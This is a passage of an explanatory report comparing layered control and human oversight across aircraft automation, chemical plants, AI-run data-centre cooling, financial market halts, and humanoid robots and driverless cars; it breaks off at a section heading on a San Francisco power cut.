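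American investigators argued, as SKYbrary quotes them, that "appropriate crew management" under existing procedures would have allowed a recovery. They wanted the crew's inadequate use of electric trim and thrust listed as a cause, and the airline's failure to prepare its pilots as a contributing factor. The BEA concentrated on the period before MCAS first acted. It noted that the crew did not complete the stall procedure or carry out the checklist for unreliable airspeed, and left the thrust at its take-off setting. The captain tried three times to engage the autopilot, contrary to the stall procedure. The first officer, who had 361 flight hours, seemed overwhelmed. The BEA also criticised the airline for distributing the new MCAS information only through an electronic system that couldn't show whether pilots had understood it.

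There is good evidence that the crew could have recovered. The first Lion Air crew recovered with less information. Pilots in Boeing's simulator told investigators that it felt instinctive to trim until the column was no longer heavy, though they probably knew what kind of fault to expect. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports that some people involved in the investigation thought the pilots' performance played an even greater role than the design. John Lauber, a former NTSB member quoted in AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error*, argued that leaving out such factors loses important safety lessons.

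A certification assessment has to cover the crews who will fly the aircraft, and two of the three crews that met this fault lost control. In its 2019 report, the NTSB noted that systems should limit the consequences of any human error. It later criticized the crew, which is consistent with that view because an airline can improve its training whether or not the manufacturer should have depended on it. But the crew's mistakes explain much less about why MCAS was unsafe than the system's design does, because the design needed pilots to avoid those mistakes.

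Some of those mistakes also look more reasonable in context. Boeing's bulletin had told crews that the fault could occur only in manual flight, and the training manual recommended using the autopilot to reduce workload in abnormal situations. A captain who remembered either of these had a reason to try the autopilot. But the autopilot was using the same false reading, and during the 33 seconds it was engaged, it lowered the nose to gain speed the aircraft did not need.

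## Chemical plants and data-centre cooling, where optimisers issue the setpoints

After the MAX accidents, Boeing limited how far MCAS could move the tail, so that pilots could always overpower it. Chemical plants apply the same idea more thoroughly. The controllers that optimise a plant for profit can move it only within limits that separate equipment enforces. Some data-centre cooling now works similarly, with AI choosing the setpoints.

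### The layers of a process plant

*Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (2023) describes the usual hierarchy. The rates below are typical of a large continuous plant such as an oil refinery.

| Layer | How often it acts | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling | days to weeks | chooses products and raw materials |
| Real-time optimisation | every few hours | computes the most profitable temperatures, flows and purities |
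| Model predictive control | about once a minute | moves many setpoints together towards that operating point |
| Regulatory control | every second or faster | holds each flow, level, pressure and temperature at its setpoint |

A regulatory loop usually handles one measurement and one valve. In a distillation column, which separates liquids by their boiling points, extra steam at the bottom changes the purity of the product at both ends, so two separate purity loops would disturb each other. Model predictive control handles both together. It uses a model of the column to predict the next hour or two, finds the sequence of moves with the lowest penalty, and makes the first move. A minute later it repeats the whole calculation with new measurements. The penalty is typically

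sum over the coming steps of (distance from target)² + w × (size of move)².

The search excludes any plan predicted to cross a limit, such as a maximum pressure. A larger w makes the controller gentler. *A Dual-level Model Predictive Control Scheme for Multi-timescale Dynamical Systems* (2019) lists robots, urban traffic and data centres among the other uses of the method.

### A shutdown system that takes no orders

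A plant that handles dangerous materials also has a safety shutdown system with its own sensors, logic and valves. On a reactor, it might close the feed valve whenever two of its three pressure sensors read more than 12 bar. None of the layers in the table can raise that threshold or reopen the valve. Operators can trigger a shutdown, but they can't restart until the pressure has fallen and someone has reset the system. Compressed air holds the valve open against a spring, so the valve also closes if the air supply fails.

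The case for separate equipment is partly numerical. A shutdown valve hardly ever moves, so it can stick without anyone noticing. Suppose it sticks once in 50 years on average and engineers test it every year. A stuck valve goes unnoticed for about six months on average, so the protection is missing about 1% of the time. If the ordinary controllers let the pressure run away once in ten years, the two failures coincide about once in 1,000 years. This estimate holds only if the failures are independent. If both systems relied on one pressure sensor and it stuck at a low reading, the controller would raise the pressure and the shutdown system would not react.

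Separate equipment can also fail from neglect. At the Buncefield fuel depot north of London in 2005, a tank's level gauge stuck while the tank was being filled with petrol, and the independent high-level switch that should have stopped the filling also failed. The tank overflowed and the vapour exploded.

A simple rule is enough for this job because a stopped plant is usually safe. The relays that disconnected power plants in Spain followed equally simple rules, but each disconnection put the rest of the grid in more danger.

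### Why real-time optimisation waits, and what merging it would change

Most real-time optimisers use a steady-state model, which describes the plant after everything has settled. The optimiser adjusts this model to fit the current measurements, then computes the best operating point. If the plant is still changing, the fit will be wrong. Suppose a reactor turns 65 of every 100 tonnes of feed into product, but 5 of those tonnes are collecting in a tank. The model assumes that no tank is filling, so fitting it to the 60 tonnes that leave gives a yield of 60%, and the optimiser chooses conditions for a worse catalyst than the plant has. To avoid this, the software waits until the readings stop drifting before it fits the model.

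Waiting for the plant to settle before optimising costs money. Suppose that after each change in the feed, the old setpoints cost €200 an hour more than the best ones. The plant takes four hours to settle, then two more to move to the new operating point, during which the loss falls steadily to zero. Each change costs 4 × 200 + 2 × 100 = €1,000. If the feed changes every three hours, the plant never settles, so the optimiser never runs and the loss stays at €200 an hour, or €4,800 a day.

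Economic model predictive control merges the optimiser with the layer below. It still predicts, makes one move and repeats, but it minimises operating cost, roughly the cost of feed and energy minus the value of the product, instead of the distance from target. If it detected each feed change immediately and still needed two hours to move the plant, each change would cost €200, and eight changes a day would cost €1,600 instead of €4,800. It can also save money by varying the plant's operation over time, for example by filling a product tank while electricity is cheap and drawing on it when the price rises, which a steady-state model can't represent.

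Engineers can get much of this saving without merging the layers, by estimating the feed composition from readings that are still changing, so that the optimiser can issue new setpoints straight away. Merging them brings further benefit mainly when prices or feeds change about as fast as the plant responds, which agrees with Skogestad's view that one large controller is worthwhile only where the time scales overlap.

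Keeping the layers apart also makes the plant easier to run. In the layered design, a rise in the price of steam moves the target, but w still determines how quickly the controller approaches it. In the merged controller, prices also affect the tuning. If steam doubles in price, the controller may cut steam use faster as well as further, and a previously smooth loop may start to oscillate. A merged controller that plans two hours ahead also assigns no value to what remains in a tank afterwards, so its cheapest plan is to empty the tank. Designers can correct this by pricing the remaining stock, or by requiring every plan to end at a good steady state, which they then have to compute.

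Separate layers also make faults easier to find. If a temperature starts to oscillate, engineers can switch off the optimiser and freeze its setpoints. If the oscillation continues, they look for the fault in the layers below. With one merged program, engineers can't run this test. Operators also lose the simple check of comparing a setpoint with a reading. If a merged controller drains a tank, it may be following a profitable plan or acting on a faulty level sensor, and an operator can tell which only if the display shows the plan. The proposal to remove layers from grid frequency control avoids much of this difficulty, because it leaves a wider gap between the layers that remain.

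### Google's cooling, from advice to direct control

Data-centre cooling has a similar structure. Simple loops hold water temperatures and fan speeds at their setpoints, which traditionally come from fixed rules written by engineers. In 2016, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind introduced software that recommended better setpoints. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018), data-centre managers decided whether to follow each recommendation, and the cooling systems used around 40% less energy. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that later work criticised that figure for its lack of peer review and reproducibility.

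The operators found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and asked for similar savings without the manual work. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the resulting system, which controlled the cooling in several data centres directly. Every five minutes, it collected readings from thousands of sensors, and neural networks predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature. The system discarded actions in which it had low confidence and any that broke the operators' safety constraints. The data centre's local control system checked the chosen actions against its own constraints before carrying them out.

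The developers also restricted the AI to a narrower operating range than the equipment allowed, giving up some savings for safety. Operators could end AI control at any time, and the on-site rules would take over smoothly. If the AI broke a safety constraint, the system automatically switched to a neutral state.

Compared with past performance, the energy needed per unit of cooling was 12% lower at launch and about 30% lower nine months later. Gamble and Gao attribute the improvement to additional training data. These are the company's own figures, and a comparison with the past can't fully separate the AI's effect from that of other changes at the sites.

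An operator can read and reject a recommendation within five minutes, but doing so 288 times a day is tedious. The change therefore differs from the automation of grid governors, which replaced people who could not have reacted in time.

### Writing the limits down

DeepMind and Google later tested a similar program in two commercial facilities with Trane Technologies, a supplier of building control systems. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes the program, which used the measured results of its earlier choices to improve later ones. Every five minutes, it read 50 measurements and evaluated 100,000 combinations of setpoints and on-off switches. A group of neural networks predicted the energy use and the readings that had to stay within limits. Where the networks disagreed, the program usually assumed the worse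 outcome. The building's own control system could alter any action before passing it on.

The program and Trane's rule-based controller ran on alternate days for three months at each site. Luo and colleagues compared hours with similar weather and load, and found that the program used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. This is better evidence than Google's earlier before-and-after figures. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats these trials as the case for reinforcement learning in commercial cooling, but leaves out Google's data centres for lack of a public primary source that establishes which method they use. The savings were smaller in hot weather and at high load, possibly because the program has little choice of settings when equipment runs near its maximum.

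Luo and colleagues needed 59 constraints on the program's actions and 24 on the resulting readings. They could guarantee that the actions met their constraints, but whether the readings did depended on correct predictions. Checking each setting against its own range would not have been enough, because some combinations of allowed settings could be unsafe. Twelve settings, each at the top or bottom of its range, make 4,096 combinations.

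The facility managers could judge whether a situation was acceptable, but they had never had to list every rule in advance. Some sets of rules left no permitted action. Some limits were so tight that Trane's own controller also broke them, and the team had to revise them during the trial. An outer loop that relies on written limits is only as safe as those limits, and a complete list is hard to compile.

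The old controller had rarely varied its settings in the training data, so the neural networks often learned to predict energy use from the other measurements and ignored the settings. Their predictions looked accurate but were useless for choosing between actions. The team detected this by testing whether predicted energy use changed as engineers expected when, for example, a chiller's target temperature rose by half a degree Fahrenheit.

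They also left out the decision about the order in which the chillers switch on. That order can change only every few weeks and its effects last as long, which was too slow for a program that works in five-minute steps.

*Deploying Reinforcement Learning based Economizer Optimization at Scale* (Cui, Yap and colleagues, 2023) describes Amazon software that recommended hourly setpoints for more than 10,000 rooftop cooling units. Building operators entered the setpoints by hand, both because of a lack of trust in the new algorithm and because an automatic connection would also have given access to more critical settings that could disable a unit completely. The worst action therefore depends on every setting the software can reach through its connection, including those it has no reason to change.

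### Cooling trials and deployments since 2021

In a pilot that began in 2021, an AI model set the airflow in one of Meta's data-centre regions, while the permitted range of temperature and humidity stayed fixed. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) reports that the pilot cut fan energy use by 20% and water use by 4% on average. Fan power rises roughly with the cube of fan speed, so a 20% cut needs only about 7% less airflow. Meta was extending the system to its other existing data centres in 2024.

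A trial in a commercial data centre in China went further and replaced the simple loops. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, had a learned program set the fan speeds and water valves of the cooling units directly. The data centre's operator first let it control 4 of the 11 units in a room, then 6, and finally all 11. In 2,000 hours it caused no temperature violations, and the ratio of cooling-unit energy to server energy fell by 14% to 21%.

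The largest reductions come from comparing autumn runs with the old controllers' results in May, so the season or other changes may have contributed. In one room, the saving was about 4 kW, while the servers drew about 550 kW. On a small test rig, two other learned methods saved energy but let the servers get too warm. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) describes a more cautious design, which first trains the program to imitate existing control and then corrects its unsafe actions before they take effect. This design caused far fewer temperature violations than a program that relied on penalties during training.

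Many studies still test on models of data centres. In *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026), learned programs control the cooling in a detailed simulation based on a real site.

The newest deployments act much faster because thousands of AI chips can go from idle to full power within seconds. A conventional liquid-cooling controller responds only after the coolant warms up, which takes three to five minutes, according to Phaidra (2026), a company whose chief executive, Jim Gao, worked on Google's system. Phaidra's software monitors the power drawn by the racks and sends new setpoints to the cooling units in under 10 seconds. The company reports that this cut temperature overshoots by 75% to 80% in live tests, and that the cloud provider CoreWeave is extending the software across its liquid-cooled data centres. These are a vendor's claims, but the mechanism is plausible because rack power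 rises before the coolant warms up.

Nobody can review a setpoint in those 10 seconds, so people depend entirely on the limits and the option to switch the AI off. Switching it off helps less if operators use the AI's better control to run warmer coolant, as Phaidra suggests. Suppose chips slow down when the coolant is 8 °C above its usual temperature, and a sudden load raises it by 8 °C under the old controller and 2 °C with the AI. An operator who raises the usual temperature by 5 °C saves chiller energy and keeps a margin of 3 °C. If the AI then drops out, the old controller works as it did before, but the next such spike exceeds the margin by 5 °C and the chips slow down.

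### Two valves in a butadiene plant

At a synthetic rubber plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, ENEOS Materials uses reinforcement learning to control a distillation column that purifies butadiene. ENEOS chose this column because conventional controllers had never managed it well. Operators had been adjusting two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*. ENEOS has kept conventional control where it works.

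The automation company Yokogawa trained the software on a simulator built from plant data. Then, for six months, operators reviewed its suggestions and entered the ones they accepted. In early 2022, the software ran the column for 35 days without a manual takeover or any product outside specification. ENEOS formally adopted it in 2023, and by 2026 it had run for more than four years, through seasonal changes and maintenance shutdowns. Yokogawa (2023) reports a 40% cut in steam use compared with manual control. The figures come from the two companies, and Yokogawa sponsored Control Global's article.

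The AI moves the valves directly instead of sending setpoints to a lower control loop, but fixed rules restrict what it can do. The plant's alarms stay active, as do its interlocks, which automatically block dangerous combinations of actions. Operators can also stop the AI and return to the conventional control system. During the first 35 days, several operators phoned a manager to ask whether they could stop it, because it was moving the valves in ways they hadn't thought of. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* quotes staff who say they are now comfortable with the AI and have learned from its moves.

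In October 2025, Yokogawa announced a larger installation at Saudi Aramco's Fadhili gas plant, where several AI agents together control the removal of acid gases. Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone* reports that the agents were introduced in three phases, that they use the plant's existing safety functions, and that a detailed evaluation was still under way. Industry EMEA's *Aramco and Yokogawa Commission Autonomous AI Control Agents* reports savings of 10% to 15% in steam and amine, the solvent that absorbs the gases, and 5% in power.

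### Learned targets, fixed limits

Most of these systems put AI in the middle of the hierarchy, rather than giving it the fast decisions and people the slow ones. The AI chooses targets every few minutes or hours, simple control loops act on them within seconds, and a separate system enforces the limits. People write the limits and can switch the AI off. Even where a learned program controls the equipment directly, as in Yokkaichi, the process is slow enough that operators used to do the same job by hand.

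This arrangement uses learning where a mistake mostly wastes energy, and fixed rules where a mistake could damage something. It also makes it easier to tolerate output that varies from one occasion to the next. Gerhard Koch of Siemens Energy, writing in POWER, objects to such variability in process plants, as critics of language models do in grid control rooms, but the risk depends on the layer. If an optimiser sets the water temperature to 7.0 °C on one occasion and 7.3 °C on the next, the loop below holds either value steadily. A shutdown threshold that varied like this would be much more dangerous, because nobody could be sure when the valve would close.

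The human exit is the weaker part, because anyone who joined the Yokkaichi crew after 2022 may have had little practice at adjusting the two valves. This is the loss of skill that Bainbridge described. A plant could keep the exit usable by running the column by hand for one eight-hour shift a month, which would give up about 1% of the steam saving.

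## Automated trading and market halts

An exchange can suspend share trading for five seconds or a whole day without physical danger, much as operators can safely stop most chemical plants. Exchanges use such halts to give slower programs and people time to act. But no mass or heat limits how fast a share's price can move, because the price is whatever the latest buyer and seller agreed on.

The speeds below are order-of-magnitude estimates.

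| Layer | Speed | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange's matching computer | microseconds | pairs buy orders with sell orders |
| High-frequency trading programs | microseconds to milliseconds | buy and quickly resell, holding little |
| Order routers | milliseconds | split a customer's order among exchanges |
| Execution algorithms | minutes to hours | spread a large order over time |
| Traders and risk managers | minutes to hours | choose strategies, switch programs off |
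| Regulators | months to years | write the limits |

Waiting buy orders cushion a fall in price. If buyers want 1,000 shares at every cent below $50, a sale of 10,000 shares lowers the price by 10 cents. If they want only 100 at each cent, the same sale lowers it by a dollar. These orders slow a fall in price much as spinning generators slow a fall in a grid's frequency. But a trader can cancel an order in milliseconds, whereas a generator can't withhold its stored energy when the frequency falls.

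### 6 May 2010, minute by minute

On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by 5% to 6% within minutes and recovered almost as fast. Staff at two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed the afternoon's events in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). The figures here come mostly from the edited summary in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

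Investors were already nervous about Greek debt when a mutual fund company decided to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. E-Minis are futures that follow the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies. The company used a program that sold at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time, and the sale took 20 minutes. In an earlier sale, the company had combined manual orders with programs that considered price and time as well as volume, and selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours.

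A volume target makes the program sell slowly in a quiet market, but it also makes the program sell faster when its buyers resell what they bought, because resales add to volume. If other trading is steady and each contract the program sells is resold five times, the program's sales settle at about twice the rate they would reach without the resales. With eleven resales per contract, its sales would grow every minute.

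| New York time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:30 | Waiting buy orders for E-Minis total $2.65 billion, down from nearly $6 billion that morning |
| 2:32 | The fund's program starts selling |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | The E-Mini falls about 3%, and high-frequency traders start selling the contracts they had bought |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts, buying only about 200 more than they sell, and the price falls another 1.7% |
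| 2:45:28 | With about $58 million of buy orders left, the futures exchange's software pauses trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price stabilises and then rises |
| 2:51 | The fund's program stops selling |
| 3:00 | Most shares are back at normal prices |

CME Group, which runs the futures exchange, reported that the price had fallen 12.75 points, about 1.2%, in half a second, on the sale of only 1,100 contracts. According to a statement published by the SEC, the last 6 points took five milliseconds and came from stop orders, which are standing instructions to sell once the price falls to a given level. Each sale can push the price down to the next trader's level, much as each tripped plant in Spain raised the voltage at its neighbours. The exchange's software is designed to interrupt this kind of cascade.

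Five seconds is long for a program but too short for most people to reconsider an investment, so this pause mainly gave new buy orders time to arrive. The fund's program kept selling for more than five minutes while prices rose, which suggests that the problem had been more a shortage of buyers than an excess of sellers. The timing makes it plausible that the pause helped, but a single event can't show what would have happened without it.

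The trouble then moved to individual shares. Many trading firms had programs that stopped automatically when prices moved too far, so that staff could work out whether the prices were real, how much the firm had lost and whether the exchanges would cancel trades. Some firms went back to trading by hand, but could follow only some shares because volume had risen nearly tenfold. Others withdrew completely. Stopping was reasonable for each firm, but it left fewer buyers in a market that was still open.

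Some sell orders could be filled only at stub quotes, placeholder prices that trading firms post far from the market to meet a duty to always quote a price. Some shares traded for a penny and others for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. The risk of cancellation made some firms less willing to buy, because a firm that buys a falling share often sells something similar to offset the risk, and if the exchange cancels the purchase, the firm is left with only the sale.

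The existing market-wide halt did not trigger because it required a 10% fall, and the market fell about 9%. Even a 10% fall would not have stopped trading, because that threshold did not apply after 2:30 p.m.

The cause is still disputed. According to Encyclopedia.pub, US prosecutors charged a trader, Navinder Sarao, in 2015 with offences that included spoofing just before the crash. Spoofing means placing orders intending to cancel them. His orders may have made the market more fragile, but that would not make the fund's program any safer.

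### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a broker that accounted for about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, its software bought and sold shares that no customer had ordered, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the incident. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight's order router split each customer order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. An old function, Power Peg, counted the shares already traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counting code elsewhere and did not retest Power Peg. This left Power Peg as a control loop without feedback, because it could still send orders but could not track how many shares had traded.

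In July 2012, Knight installed code meant to replace Power Peg and reused the flag that had once activated it. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. The flag, in effect a mode switch, now selected the new function on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

When trading opened, 212 customer orders reached the eighth server, which kept sending orders to the market long after the customers' orders had been filled. In 45 minutes Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 1,500 a second. By the end it owned about $3.5 billion of some stocks and had sold short about $3.15 billion of others. In 37 stocks the price moved more than 10% while Knight made over half the trades.

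Before the market opened, starting at about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 e-mails with the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read such messages. After the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account that collected unmatched trades from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where the position came from. The monitoring tool gave no automatic alerts, did not display the limits and lagged when volume was high.

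Knight had no written procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so its engineers looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, a natural response to a suspect update. But the old code still contained Power Peg, and the flag then activated it on those servers too.

The account had a limit of $2 million, but no software enforced it. Knight's unwanted positions grew by about $150 million a minute on average, so the account would have passed its limit in under a second. If a manager had disconnected the router after 60 seconds, Knight would still have held about $150 million of positions, whereas an automatic block would have kept them to a few million. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some of one trading group's strategies.

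Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the first case under the SEC's market access rule, according to the SEC (2013). The rule, adopted in 2010 before the accident, requires brokers to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, or that look erroneous or duplicated. Each broker sets its own limits, and its chief executive must certify the controls every year. Knight's chief executive signed a certificate in March 2012, but it mistakenly stated only that the firm had "processes" for complying.

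### Price bands and market-wide halts

Pre-trade checks stop a broker's own errors, while other limits apply to prices regardless of who is trading. For normal trading hours, the LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) describes the current price bands, known as limit up-limit down, and the New York Stock Exchange's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024) describes the current circuit breakers.

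| What the limit covers | Threshold | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Shares above $3 in the S&P 500 or the Russell 1000, a broader index | 5% from the recent average price | no trades outside the band, and possibly a five-minute pause |
| Most other shares above $3 | 10% from the recent average price | the same |
| Shares from $0.75 to $3 | 20% from the recent average price | the same |
| Whole market, Level 1 | S&P 500 down 7% from the previous close | all trading stops for at least 15 minutes |
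| Whole market, Level 2 | down 13% | the same |
| Whole market, Level 3 | down 20% | trading stops for the rest of the day |

The recent average covers the previous five minutes. A large company's share that has averaged $25 can trade between $23.75 and $26.25. If the lowest offer to sell falls to $23.75, all offers at that price must be bought or cancelled within 15 seconds. Otherwise the exchange pauses trading in the share for five minutes and can extend the pause by another five, according to the LULD Plan website. The bands for large companies' shares double in width in the last 25 minutes of the day.

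Shares reached this 15-second stage 97,195 times in 2025, 29% more than in 2024, and 10,763 of those cases led to a pause. In the rest, about eight in nine, ordinary trading or cancellations cleared the orders in time without anyone having to make a decision.

Because the band follows the price, it limits how fast a share can fall but not how far. A share that loses 1% a minute stays roughly 2% to 4% below its five-minute average, inside a 5% band, and can lose 18% in 20 minutes without a pause. The limit on the original MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX similarly applied to each activation and not to the total across activations.

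Market-wide halts limit the total decline only within a single day. In April 2025, after the US government announced sweeping tariffs, the S&P 500 fell 4.8% on one day and 6.0% on the next, losing more than a tenth of its value without triggering a Level 1 halt on either day. That is probably the right result, because investors were reacting to real news, and a halt meant for disorderly trading shouldn't prevent them from changing their minds about what companies are worth.

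Futures have their own price limit outside normal hours, and exchanges widened it from 5% to 7% after 2020. NBC Miami describes a night when futures on an index of smaller companies briefly fell to the 7% limit and then rebounded.

### Do halts calm a market?

The first market-wide halt in the United States, on 27 October 1997, did not stop the fall. Trading stopped for 30 minutes after a 4.5% drop, and when it resumed the market fell to the next trigger, at 7%. The next halts came on four days in March 2020, at the start of the pandemic. The New York Stock Exchange concluded that the 2020 halts had calmed the market without causing harm. The SEC's *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2022) made the rules permanent. It called the evidence on volatility "not conclusive" but agreed that the halts did not appear to have done harm.

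The question is hard to settle because halts happen only on extreme days. On the four days with halts in 2020, early-morning trading in a large S&P 500 fund was already five to nine times its January level, so ordinary days are a poor comparison.

Halts could also make a fall worse by leading investors to sell earlier. An investor who must sell today and expects a halt at 7% has a reason to sell at 6%. China's experience in January 2016 fits this account. Its rules stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. On 7 January, the market fell 5% within 15 minutes of opening and reached 7% within minutes of resuming. The regulator suspended the rules that day, after four days of use. Chinese shares were falling for other reasons too, but the gap of two percentage points between the halts, compared with six between Levels 1 and 2 in the United States,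 gave holders little time and a strong reason to hurry.

### What people do with the time

The value of a longer halt depends on whether anyone uses the time. After a market-wide halt, each share listed on the New York Stock Exchange reopens through an auction, in which the exchange collects orders and sets a single price for them. A designated market maker, the firm responsible for trading in that share, can run the auction by hand if conditions require. The auction replaces the decisions that programs had been making thousands of times a second with one decision, and allows minutes to prepare for it.

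Grid operators can't pause the grid while they think, because consumers keep drawing power, and an electricity market has to keep up with that demand. Pilots can't pause a falling aircraft either. Trading can be halted, but the halt has to cover every place where people can trade the same risk. During the 2010 flash crash, traders who bought E-Mini futures sold the underlying shares at the same moment, which spread the selling from one market to the other. In March 2020, the halts covered more than 9,000 shares and funds and some 900,000 series of options, which are contracts to buy or sell shares at a set price. About 5,000 options trades still went through after the halts began, and the exchanges cancelled them.

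The Bank of England warned in April 2025 that wider use of AI in trading could lead firms to take similar positions and act alike under stress, which would amplify a shock. Fixed rules had this effect in 2010, when firms' separate safety pauses took buyers out of the market at the same time. A broker's pre-trade check works the same way whether a fixed rule or a learned model produced the order. But each broker checks only its own orders, so a hundred small sales by similar models could all pass.

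Trading will soon continue through most of the night. Under the SEC's *Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026), price bands should apply from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m. starting on 6 December 2026. The exchange that lists a share will set its band once, from 20% below the lower of the closing price and the 7:45 p.m. price to 20% above the higher. If a share closes at $100 and trades at $90 at 7:45, it can move between $72 and $120 all night. Unlike the daytime band, this one limits the total move, but reaching its edge will not trigger an automatic pause. Staff at the listing exchange will have to decide whether to halt the share when few people are trading, and a halt will last for the rest of the night session.

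## Robots and driverless cars with slow and fast neural networks

Exchanges and brokers write their limits on trading programs in dollars and shares, which anyone can check. Some new robots have neural networks in both the slow and fast layers, and the slow network commands the faster one by sending it a list of numbers that have no units. Driverless cars still have people in the slow loop, but a small team has to answer questions from a whole fleet.

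### Three networks in one humanoid robot

A humanoid robot made by the American company Figure has three networks, according to Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*.

| Layer | What it does | What it passes down | Updates per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| System 2 | interprets the scene and an instruction such as "Carry the bowls to the counter" | a learned list of numbers | not stated |
| System 1 | combines cameras, touch and joint positions | targets for every joint | 200 |
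| System 0 | keeps the robot balanced and follows the targets | commands to the motors | 1,000 |

These layers resemble the decision, trajectory and feedback layers that Matni and colleagues describe. System 0 updates five times as often as System 1, just above the minimum ratio of 4 from the first section, although update rates are not time constants. In Figure's longest demonstration, the robot unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in four minutes with 61 actions, or about one every four seconds. System 1 issues about 800 sets of joint targets in that time. A System 2 that needed half a second per decision could keep up with this pace but would be too slow to catch a falling bowl.

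Balance needs the fastest layer because a standing robot tips over like an upright broom. If its centre of mass is one metre above the floor, a small lean grows by a factor of 2.7 about every 0.3 seconds. If a correction arrives much later than that, the robot can stay upright only by taking a step. Neither a person working remotely nor a large network that takes half a second to process an image could correct the lean in time.

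A single large network could compute the next half second of movement at once, but the robot would then carry it out without feedback, as Ferrell's operators did with their remote arm. Splitting the work between slow and fast networks avoids this. Figure's post doesn't compare the layered design with a single network and gives no success rates, so it shows that the design can work but not how much the layers contribute.

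Figure did remove the division between walking and handling objects. Older humanoid robots often have a separate controller for each, and a program that switches between them, so the robot walks, stops, reaches, grasps and then walks again. Figure argues that this switching is slow and brittle, because lifting something changes the robot's balance and taking a step changes what it can reach. In Simon's terms, arms and legs do not form a nearly decomposable system. Helix 02 therefore controls the whole body together and divides the work only by speed.

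### Commands without units

System 2 sends a list of numbers called a latent, which gets its meaning during training. An operator can compare a setpoint of 55 °C with a thermometer, but if one number in a latent moves from 0.31 to 0.35, nobody can tell from that change alone whether the robot will reach for a different cup or grip the same one harder.

Limits are also harder to write for a latent than for joint targets. Joint targets describe the body, so an engineer can cap a joint's speed or force regardless of what the networks compute. A rule such as "never carry a knife over someone's hand" has no obvious counterpart in a latent. Engineers could filter the natural-language instructions before they reach System 2, or check the planned movement against a camera's estimate of where the hand is. Filtering misses any error System 2 makes in turning words into numbers, and the camera check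 depends on recognising the knife and the hand.

The latent also specifies no path, so nobody can measure how far the robot has strayed from one. A person has to judge from the robot's behaviour, and if it puts a bowl in the wrong place, they may not be able to tell whether System 2 chose the wrong place or System 1 missed the right one.

Engineers can run some tests without interpreting the numbers in the latent. If an arm starts to shake, they can hold the latent constant to find out which layer is at fault, much as plant engineers freeze an optimiser's setpoints. Engineers could also train a program to translate latents into words, but they would have to check it again whenever they retrained either network.

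Chemical plants keep simple rules in their fastest layers, but Helix 02 uses a neural network there. This network, System 0, has 10 million parameters and replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. An engineer could read a line of that code and work out what it did, which is harder to do with a network's parameters. Figure trained System 0 entirely in simulation, on more than 1,000 hours of human motion data.

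A stop button is also less useful here than in a plant. Closing a feed valve usually leaves a reactor safe, but a standing robot that loses power falls on whatever is next to it. It can crouch safely only if System 0 keeps working. An arm moving at one metre per second also crosses its whole reach before most people could press the button. Caps on force and speed would therefore protect bystanders better than a supervisor could. In this robot, the outer loop that commands the fast layers is AI, and the person only supplies a goal every few minutes.

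### Cars that send questions to people

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, keeps people closer to the driving. Its *Advice, not control* (2026) reports a fleet of 3,000 cars with about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time, or about 43 cars per agent. The agents don't watch the cars continuously. When the software meets an ambiguous situation, it sends a question to an agent, who answers and is then free to help other cars. The software keeps driving and can reject the advice.

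Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, described a similar arrangement in a letter to US Senator Edward Markey. Waymo's letter to Markey adds that agents take seconds on average to answer, and that the software resolves the vast majority of its questions before an agent replies. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven companies he wrote to declined to say how often their cars send questions to remote staff. It also reports that Tesla's remote staff can drive a car themselves at up to 10 miles per hour, which the other companies generally rule out.

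In a normal cascade, the outer loop sends a new setpoint on its own schedule. Here the cars determine when the people act, so each person's workload depends on how many cars meet something unusual at the same time.

### The San Francisco power cut

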